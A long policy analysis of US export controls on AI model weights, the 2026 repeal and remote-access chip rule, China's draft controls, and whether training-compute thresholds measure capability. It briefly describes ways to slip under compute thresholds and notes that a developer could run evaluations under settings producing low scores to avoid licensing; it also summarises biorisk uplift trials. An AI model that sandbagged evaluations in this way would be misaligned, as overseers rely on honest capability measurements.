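A defender could answer that most customers can use the model through an API, and that distance adds little delay. Warsaw is about 7,000 kilometers from northern Virginia's data centers, so a signal in optical fiber takes at least 70 milliseconds to get there and back. A person typing to a chatbot would hardly notice that delay. If a customer needed a faster connection, an American company could host the model in Warsaw under the license exception.

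This answer works for most commercial customers, but not for a defense ministry that needs the weights on its own machines because it will not send secret documents to a foreign company's servers. Foreign cloud providers also lost a line of business that their American competitors could keep. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which wanted strong controls, acknowledged that overly broad or complex rules could hinder legitimate trade and international cooperation.

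### Foreign-trained models and allies

The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the rule had "inexplicably" left more than twenty NATO allies, such as Poland and Czechia, off the list of low-risk countries. Twelve of the 18 listed economies belonged to NATO, which had 31 members besides the United States, so the rule actually left out 19 allies, still a majority of the alliance.

BIS chose countries whose governments had taken measures to prevent diversion and whose companies were in a position to use advanced AI in the common interest, whether or not they were allies. These are sensible criteria for deciding where to store weights that someone might steal. But a government that had promised to defend the United States in a war would find it hard to accept that its companies could not be trusted with the weights of a commercial AI model.

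The provision on foreign-trained models made this harder to accept because it gave Washington a say over models that these countries' own companies had trained. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), said these countries might start "de-risking" from the United States, as Western governments had tried to do with China. It predicted a slow drift away from American control rather than open rebellion.

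Without some such provision, however, the control would have been easy to avoid. An American developer could have trained its next model at a subsidiary in Warsaw and exported the weights from there. BIS could have closed this gap with a narrower provision that covered foreign subsidiaries of American companies but not independent developers in allied countries. That would not have stopped an independent Polish developer from selling its model to a Chinese company, but Washington could have tried to address that risk through an agreement with Poland.

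The broad provision also gave BIS authority over foreign models that mostly did not exist yet, since few models of any origin were above the threshold in early 2025. But it began damaging relations with allies immediately. Morrison Foerster recounts that by May, industry and American allies were protesting against the rule as a whole.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted the government to press other countries harder. It recommended that importing countries, including allies, either uphold American export controls or face strict limits on their imports. Its main concern was chip smuggling, which allies can help stop. This pressure is easier to justify for chips that have already gone missing than for models that an ally's own companies might train.

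### Customers who turn elsewhere

If American suppliers are unreliable, customers may buy elsewhere. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that the rule would push foreign customers to other computing systems, even if those systems were less advanced and less secure. It cited reports of Alibaba Cloud offering more AI models overseas and of Huawei opening a data center in Egypt.

The easiest alternative to controlled weights was an open model. A Polish developer that needed a license to sell its weights abroad could publish them without one. CSIS called this open-weight exemption an "escape hatch" because it gave countries outside the list of allies a reason to support open development, while China was presenting itself as the main backer of open models through DeepSeek and other projects.

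The incentive to publish weights was weak for a developer that depends on selling access to its model, but a government-funded laboratory has no such sales to lose. The rule was therefore most likely to encourage publication by national AI projects, which are the projects governments would start if they wanted to depend less on American companies.

In early 2025 customers had few alternatives as good as American models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy cited Epoch's finding that only three of 29 models trained at the scale of GPT-4 were Chinese. Foreign companies could also keep using the best American models through APIs. These two answers to critics of the controls would weaken as foreign and open models improved.

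A switch to an open model would not have defeated BIS's security aims, since anyone can already download an open model's weights without stealing them. But the American developer would lose the customer, and nobody would monitor the customer's requests for misuse. The objection is therefore mainly about American business and influence, which BIS also said it wanted to protect.

### The repeal

In its May 2025 press release announcing that it would not enforce the rule, BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These reasons match the objections about burdens and allies, but they apply to the whole rule, and BIS gave no separate reason for dropping the weights control.

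For the next 18 months, companies had to decide how far to rely on a press release. The law firm Pillsbury describes these as risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to determine whether the press release was legally a "rule". Her request led to GAO's 2026 decision.

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026, clarifying that companies with a headquarters or parent in China still needed a license for advanced chips, even at their offices elsewhere. That requirement dated from 2023, and the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never covered it.

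The formal repeal took effect on November 19, 2026. Besides ECCN 4E091, BIS deleted the license requirement for weights, the provision on foreign-trained models, the warning to cloud providers known as red flag 28, and the legal definition of "model weights" (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). It also deleted the license exception that had let American and allied companies hold weights abroad, which they no longer needed.

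In the summary and background of the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security presents the repeal as a formal step to complete what it had announced in May 2025. It gives no reason there for dropping the weights control in particular. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention model weights. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that an executive order told agencies to use for AI.)

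However, Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept some parts of the Diffusion Rule, namely the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips and an exception for companies that manufacture chips. Since BIS was willing to keep parts it found useful, it is unlikely to have deleted the weights control by accident. The reason is still unclear, as officials could have thought the control ineffective, too burdensome or unnecessary.

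After the repeal, an American developer could sell a copy of its weights to a cloud provider in Warsaw without the license the Diffusion Rule had required. A Polish company could also train a model on rented chips in Virginia and transfer the weights to Poland. The government no longer had a general rule for closed weights, but it could still restrict particular models, as the Commerce Department did with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

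### The 2026 control on remote access

The new rule restricts the use of American chips by companies from China, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau. These companies already needed a license to obtain advanced chips, but they could rent time on chips in another country. For example, a Chinese developer could train a model over the internet on chips in a Malaysian data center.

This was possible because BIS had long treated remote computing differently from shipping hardware. In 2009 it advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says that the new rule narrows this position. BIS had also usually held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it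 on an American server if they cannot download it. The Commerce Department had departed from that view by counting use of the two Claude models as an export in its order on them.

The 2026 rule still relies on chip controls. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that supplies companies from the restricted countries with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. BIS will review each application on its merits. The requirement also applies to later changes, so a data center that buys chips for local customers needs a license once it starts supplying a Chinese company above the limit.

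At about 15,800 TPP each, 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. If a developer used all of them for a year at 40 percent of top speed:

- 760 chips would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second;
- a year has about 31.5 million seconds;
- the total would be about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, or close to 10^25.

At that rate, reaching the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 would take more than ten years. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly double the speed, but it would still take more than five years. The 25,000-chip cluster that could reach the threshold in 117 days is about 33 times the new limit. The remote-access control can therefore block a training run that approaches the old threshold long before the developer has produced any weights.

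A developer might try to rent smaller amounts of computing power from several data centers. The rule adds together the computing power of "linked" centers, which share work and data over a network as if they were one facility. Renting from unconnected centers would avoid this, but the chips would be much less useful for training one large model because they have to keep exchanging results during training.

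The limit will allow fewer chips as hardware improves. Some members of the Semiconductor Industry Association reported in 2025 that the TPP of their products had risen nearly fourfold in two years. About 190 chips with four times the TPP of an H100 would reach the limit. The association had already called the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small buyers, 26.9 million TPP a year, outdated. The new limit is less than half of that, though it applies to fewer customers.

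BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online store. Data centers that were already supplying restricted companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue.

The remote-access control makes it harder to train a rival model, whereas the weights control tried to keep rivals from obtaining a finished one. Someone who steals a trillion-weight model could run about 30 copies on 760 H100s, which is too few to serve millions of customers but might be enough for a hacking group. The remote-access control also does nothing about a terrorist group that obtains weights and rents a small number of chips through a company from an unrestricted country.

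The repeal also did not end disputes with other governments. The new rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter files reports, so local cloud providers in these countries again face restrictions that their American competitors avoid. BIS also said it might respond with import restrictions or a lower export-control status if a country tolerates evasion.

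BIS may not have chosen this approach. According to the BIS press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

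### China's draft

A month before the American repeal, China proposed export controls on some of its own AI technology. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalog of prohibited or restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others concern medicine and solar power.

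An annex defining the scope of each technology would reportedly restrict a model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests: 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten models. If so, China would be using the compute threshold that the United States was about to remove from its regulations, though the other two tests could also cover models trained with less compute.

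The ranking test could cover a model that an efficient developer had trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which BIS's threshold would not have covered. But a developer can't know a model's ranking before training it, and the ranking could change whenever a competitor released something better. Unless one of the other tests also covered it, a model might be controlled in March and free to export in June without changing at all.

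The parameter test is simple to apply, but it measures only size, so it would cover a model with 2 trillion weights however little its developer had trained it. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight used. A model that uses all 2 trillion weights for every token would therefore reach 10^26 operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token, and a model of the same size that used 5 percent would need about 167 trillion tokens.

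| | US weights control (2025) | US remote-access control (2026) | China's draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled item | Closed model weights | Advanced chips in data centers serving restricted companies | 23 kinds of AI technology |
| Main test | 10^26 training operations | More than 12 million TPP | Reportedly 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking |
| Foreign parties affected | All, with an exception for companies from 18 allied economies | Companies from China, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Recipients anywhere outside China |
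| Published technology | Exempt | No separate exemption | Exempt if already public |

China's ministries began collecting information before the catalog was final. Since October 16, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before each export, giving the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The requirement covers transfers of ownership and licenses for use abroad. It also applies when a foreign party takes control of the owner of technology inside China, even if no file crosses the border.

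Public comments closed on November 15, 2026, and the registration requirement continues until the ministries put a revised catalog into effect. If the final version restricts China's strongest closed models, foreign customers will find it harder to replace an American model with a copy of a Chinese one. Open models would remain an alternative, because the draft excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

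That exclusion is narrower than the American one. BIS exempted any weights their developer chose to publish, while China's announcement exempts technology already in the public domain. The announcement gives no guidance on models that are about to be published. An open license lets people abroad use the model, so the developer might have to register before publishing. The announcement itself provides for automatic licenses only for certain biomedical agreements in which the Chinese owner keeps its rights.

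## Does training compute measure capability well enough?

China's draft reportedly puts 10^26 operations beside two other tests, so that one can catch a model another misses. BIS relied on the operation count alone. Good research supported that choice, but it mostly compared models built in the same way. BIS needed compute to sort models from different developers, built in different years with different methods, and the evidence for that is weaker.

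### Loss, weights and data

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. It gives a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50 percent and 0.11 if it was 90 percent. The average penalty over a large amount of text is the model's loss, so a lower loss means better predictions.

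Loss falls in a regular way as developers add weights and data, a pattern known as a scaling law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula, in which N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two shrink as the model and data grow.

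Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more data. The approximation works well for real models. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is 3.8 × 10^25, which matches Meta's own figure, cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026).

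The table applies Hoffmann's formula to three invented models.

| Weights | Tokens | Operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 billion | 5.3 trillion | 10^25 | 1.853 |
| 1 trillion | 16.7 trillion | 10^26 | 1.805 |
| 10 trillion | 1.67 trillion | 10^26 | 1.861 |

From the first row to the second, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 0.05, but that is nearly 30 percent of the loss above the 1.69 floor. The third model uses as many operations as the second but is far too large for its data, and it predicts slightly worse than the first. Later researchers re-estimated the constants, and with their values this poor split between model size and data wastes most of the extra compute instead of all of it. Competent developers avoid such splits, so among models trained with one method, the number of operations is a good guide to loss.

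Predicting capability from loss is less certain. Models with lower loss tend to do better at most tasks, but the formula doesn't give the loss at which a model becomes able to plan a cyberattack.

### Compute as a first filter

The best defense of compute thresholds is that they are practical, even if compute is only loosely tied to danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they prefer it to the alternatives for practical reasons. Two of these reasons also appear in *Frontier AI Regulation*. A developer knows before training how much compute a model will use, and a compute threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud company can check compute use from outside without learning how the model works.

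One answer to the worry that developers will cut compute to avoid regulation is that, with a given architecture and training method, less compute generally produces a less capable model. A developer who avoided the rules this way would therefore be building something less dangerous.

From this, Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, and generally use closer tests to decide what precautions each model needs. They accept some precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can remove any that prove unnecessary.

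Executive Order 14110 mostly followed this design, since it only required reports. Under the Diffusion Rule, crossing the same threshold triggered a license requirement. A developer could have cited tests showing that its model was harmless in a license application, but those tests would not have removed the requirement. The defense therefore supports the order's use of the threshold much better than BIS's use of it.

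Compute can be estimated before training, but this advantage also matters less for exports. A developer that has to report a training run needs to know in advance whether the rule applies. Weights are exported after training, when the finished model can be tested. An early estimate still had some value to BIS, which expected cloud providers to ask foreign customers about their plans before helping them train.

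### More capability from the same operations

Three weeks before BIS published the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. Rahman gives its training compute as 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier. DeepSeek reported that V3 did better than the Llama model on most standard tests.

Such differences come from algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. In December 2025 another paper led by Ho, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. It placed models evaluated on different benchmarks on one scale of capability, which lets researchers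 compare the training compute of equally capable models from different years.

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 takes 10^26 / g^t operations t years later. For December 2026, t is about 1.92.

| Date | Operations needed if efficiency triples each year | Operations needed if it rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
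| January 2026 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| December 2026 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^24 |

At the higher rate, a developer in December 2026 could match the capability of a threshold model from January 2025 with about as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3. The original run would have taken 25,000 H100 chips 117 days, and the new one would take them less than four. Even 760 H100s, roughly the limit in the 2026 remote-access rule, could finish it in about four months. At the lower rate, those 760 chips would need about 15 months.

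Both rates are averages, and the compute needed for the abilities BIS feared may have fallen more slowly or more quickly than the compute needed for others. A developer that does not know the best methods also gains less. Efficiency estimates also depend on knowing how much compute developers used, and Anthropic says outsiders have usually overestimated this for its models. If they overestimated it by more for recent models than for older ones, efficiency has improved faster than the calculation assumed.

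Heim and Koessler recognized that rising efficiency would weaken the link between a fixed threshold and risk, but thought this might happen gradually. A sixfold annual gain in efficiency is hard to describe as gradual, since a regulator that corrected its threshold every January would find it six times too high a year later.

### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the training algorithm strengthens the behavior that led to success. Reinforcement learning is one form of post-training, as is the fine-tuning that makes a model follow instructions.

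In 2024 Heim and Koessler cited estimates that post-training improvements could raise capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent as many operations as pre-training, so they advised regulators to leave it out of the count. BIS included it, which was the better choice once developers began to use much more compute for reinforcement learning, but counting the operations still does not measure how much capability they produce.

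Figures that Anthropic's chief science officer published in December 2026 show how large the difference can be. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan compared it with models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces several of the pairs:

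| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for the three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Ranking four OpenAI models by pre-training alone would put them in the wrong order. The o1 model scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o, though both had the same pre-training loss. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four but scored 12 points below o3.

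The comparison tests BIS's measure imperfectly. BIS counted every training operation, so reinforcement learning would have added to the totals for o1 and o3. These two models also work through a problem at length before answering, which accounts for some of their advantage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also notes that the AECI scores came from evaluations with different settings, though a gap of 12 or 15 points is hard to explain by settings alone.

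Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score on Epoch's own index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The timing does not prove that reinforcement learning caused this. But if Epoch's date is right, the change began nine months before BIS published a threshold based on the older relationship between compute and performance.

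### Reusing models and running them for longer

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, objected more broadly in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds take no account of the many techniques that greatly improve a model's performance without adding to its training operations. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the limited purpose such thresholds should serve. That is a fair answer when a threshold is used as a first filter, but it does not help BIS much.

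In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) tried to quantify the problem so that regulators could correct for it. They examined four techniques, some of which BIS had dealt with better than others.

Heavy fine-tuning was the easiest to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning improved a language model's performance by about 2 percent, a statistically significant amount, once it reached 14.4 percent of the original training compute. They recommended counting fine-tuning when it exceeded 15 percent of that compute. BIS counted all fine-tuning, except where a company stayed within the allowance for building on a published model.

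Reusing one model to train another can save much more compute. For distillation and similar methods, they recommended that regulators allow for up to about a tenfold reduction. A model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch might then need only 3 × 10^25. BIS had also anticipated this in its rule on training data from private models. A developer could still distill a published model without counting that model's training, but much of the capability it gained would already be free to download.

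Developers can also train a small model, add weights to it and continue training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. A model that would take 2 × 10^26 operations from scratch would then take between 4.8 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26, so it could fall on either side of the 10^26 threshold depending on how its developer built it. BIS's count covered all stages of training and presumably would have included the small model's, but the total would still have been lower than for training from scratch.

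The largest gap in BIS's measure is the compute a model uses when it runs, which BIS did not count. A developer or user can have a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer than would normally be optimal can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations might sometimes match one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and programming, they think extra compute per answer can replace even more training compute.

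A company with millions of customers can't easily afford a thousandfold increase in the cost of each answer, but a hacking group that needs only a few very good answers could. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per 750 words, so a thousandfold increase would bring it to less than $5. BIS wrote the control partly with such groups in mind.

The estimates are rough because they come from experiments not designed to measure compute savings. Developers can trade compute between training and running a model only within limits. They also cannot simply multiply the savings from several techniques, since some techniques may produce the same improvement in different ways.

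### Which models the rule would have covered

BIS expected the next generation of models to use at least 10^26 operations, but OpenAI's GPT-5 may have used fewer. It came out seven months after BIS published the rule, and Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate that training it took 6.6 × 10^25 operations. That is about three times the estimate for GPT-4 and two-thirds of the threshold.

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it from prices, hardware and performance. Anthropic partly broke with this practice on December 4, 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital reports that these included models that set new performance records. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that some had taken considerably fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*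 (2026). Drawing on McCandlish's comments, backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the totals include reinforcement learning.

So if the rule had been in force, Anthropic could probably have sold copies of some of the world's most capable models to a cloud provider in Warsaw without a license for the weights, and the provider would not have had to meet any of BIS's security conditions. But a less efficient developer could have needed a license to sell a weaker model.

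This result is less damaging to the rule than it first appears, because the disclosure covers only most of the year's Claude models, and the exceptions may be the strongest. Replying to backslashN, another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, observes that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, the threshold would have covered the two models that the Commerce Department restricted by name in June 2026.

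BIS's count could have been higher than Anthropic's because of the rule on training data from private models. Once a developer had one private model above the threshold, every model that relied on it for more than 10 percent of its training would also have been above the threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many Claude models this would have affected.

McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models and that regulators should also consider what a model can do. McCandlish said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's 2025 law on the safety of advanced models. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, although it expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

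David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, opposes that change. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that it would burden smaller developers and favor better-funded laboratories. Sacks put leading models at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure showed that a model can be at the frontier with less than a tenth of that figure. His concern about cost is stronger, since many more companies can afford a training run of 10^25 operations.

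### What BIS could have measured instead

BIS promised to consider better measures as they appeared, and by late 2026 developers had begun to propose some. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pre-training results back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for comparing developers by perplexity, another way of expressing loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, meaning that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

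Pachocki also proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity (the loss) of about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki did not know what those capabilities would be. Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train, even if the number of operations stays the same.

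Comparing developers is difficult, however, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two developers' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 200. If the first developer divides the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 300, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67, and the second model appears to have passed Pachocki's range. Davidmanheim warns that a direct comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic would have this fault, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. A regulator could divide the total penalty by the number of characters instead, but it would also have to give every developer the same test text and keep that text out of their training data.

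Perplexity can also miss differences in ability, as it did with o1 and GPT-4o, which had the same loss but very different abilities. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR, an organization that tests AI models, that the measure then started to fall about seven times faster in early 2026. But Radar Digital reports that measures of capability did not speed up as much. A limit based on perplexity would have changed little during years of rapid progress and then tightened suddenly. According to oaoage, Kaplan also objects that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

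Benchmark scores come closer to what BIS wanted to know, and it already relied on them in Note 2 to identify the best open model. No single test is suitable for long, because models eventually answer nearly everything correctly. An index can join many tests together, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. In its simplest form, the method gives each model an ability and each test question a difficulty, and assumes that

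chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose a model answers 73 percent of the questions on one test and 27 percent on another. The second test is two units harder than the first. If a new model takes only the second test and answers half the questions correctly, it is one unit more able than the old model. A regulator could use this method to compare models that had never taken the same test.

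The units do not have a fixed meaning, though. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a true scale, on which each point stands for the same improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. A regulator could still use the scores to rank models, but would have trouble saying how much more dangerous a model at 150 is than one at 140. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. And a developer that wants to avoid a license has reason to test its model under settings that produce a low score.

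Some state legislation combines a compute threshold with a financial one. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. SB 53 uses the same number of operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These financial tests help spare small companies, but a revenue test can miss a government laboratory that has no revenue or a new company that trains an excellent model before it has any sales.

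A limit on the cost of training would also loosen over time, when it should tighten. If the price of an operation fell by 30 percent a year, $100 million would buy about twice as many operations after two years, so developers could train larger models without reaching the limit. Better methods would meanwhile give them more capability from each operation. A revenue test avoids this problem and could have covered a large company's efficient models as well as its expensive ones, but on its own it would also have covered the company's harmless models.

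The remaining option is to test for the dangerous abilities themselves. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how a test for biological weapons might work. Evaluators have novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in an attack, let only some of them use the model, and compare how often each group succeeds. The difference is the model's uplift, the extra ability to do harm that people gain from it. Uplift is much closer than any operation count to what BIS was trying to prevent.

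Such tests are slow and expensive, and small ones can easily be inconclusive. Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, from 10 to 20 percent, but the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 14 points, so the model may have had no effect. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the evaluators would need about 385 people in each group.

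BIS could have limited the number of tests by requiring them only for models trained with more than a set amount of compute, well below 10^26 operations. Foreign customers could have used a model through its API while evaluators tested it, since the weights would still have been in the United States.

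## Did the next generation of models make catastrophic misuse easier?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not have determined how much harm a model could do even from a perfect measure of its capability. It relied instead on a forecast that the next generation of models, trained with 10^26 operations, would "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security. Researchers have since tried to measure how much newer models help people who want to cause harm.

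The forecast would justify the control only if models became more capable in dangerous subjects, that capability gave amateurs real help beyond what a search engine offers, and keeping the weights from spreading reduced the harm. Evidence for one of these claims does little to establish the others. A model may beat virologists in an exam but give an amateur little help in a laboratory. If it does help amateurs, it may help them just as much through a chatbot as through stolen weights.

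### What the government's assessments said

BIS cited two government documents from early 2024. One was the *Annual Threat Assessment* of the U.S. Intelligence Community (2024), a public summary of the main threats to the country, which BIS used to support the claim that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

The assessment that BIS cited offers little support for the claim that AI helps non-experts build weapons. The claim does not appear in the passages on new technology, weapons and terrorism. The nearest thing to it is part of a sentence on the unintended consequences of AI, which range from deepfakes to "AI-generated computer viruses or new chemical weapons". The passage on biological weapons lists advances in fields such as synthetic biology and gene editing, but not AI. The intelligence agencies offered policymakers more information in classified settings,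 so BIS may have had better evidence than it could publish.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) came closer to what BIS said. Its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished a report in late April 2024, and the department released it on June 21, according to MeriTalk. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) gives the main finding as that public AI tools could make it easier to get information about developing and delivering chemical and biological weapons. Access to a laboratory was still an obstacle. DHS was also more tentative than BIS, writing that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks", in a passage quoted by Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

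In a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, explained how it reached its findings. Her staff consulted the major developers of language models, allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics, then discussed the findings with other agencies. She described no experiments. Callahan expected AI to lower barriers for everyone, including attackers, but said it had "not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier". She wanted safeguards put in place then, rather than five years later, when the risk might be greater.

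Six months later, BIS predicted a significant change from the next generation of models. Government experts may have learned something in the meantime, but BIS did not publish it.

DHS also recommended federal guidance for biological design tools and for models specializing in biology or chemistry, including "granular release practices" for their code and weights. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had no lower threshold for such models and did not restrict their publication. The DHS report therefore supports BIS's general worry about weapons better than it supports the control BIS designed.

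### What models know about biology

Models became much more capable in subjects relevant to biological weapons. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to solve problems that arise in virology experiments. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company's Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts on this test to scoring comfortably above them within a year. The experts answered questions in their own specialties.

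The review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes evidence that frontier models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus. This is the kind of help BIS meant when it wrote about models that could provide "protocols and troubleshooting information" to non-experts.

But high scores can overstate how much a model helps an amateur. Experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. An amateur may not know what to ask, or may miss a wrong answer. The intelligence agencies reported that terrorists were already sharing weapons instructions "of varied credibility" online, so a model adds most if it helps an amateur tell good instructions from bad ones. Uplift trials test for this by comparing people with and without a model.

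### Planning an attack

In one of the earliest comparisons, in 2023, RAND had 15 teams write plans for a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts who graded the plans found no significant difference between the two groups' plans.

Anthropic got a different result with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude scored 2.53 times as high as the others, as Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) reports from Anthropic's documentation. The Claude-assisted plans also contained substantially fewer critical failures, meaning errors that would have stopped the attempt.

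Anthropic applied a stricter set of precautions, called AI Safety Level 3, to a released model for the first time because it could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not concluded that the model would enable an attack. BIS had made a stronger claim when it predicted that new models would significantly lower the barriers. Still, Anthropic reached this level of concern only four months after BIS published its forecast, and in the same month that BIS announced it would not enforce the rule.

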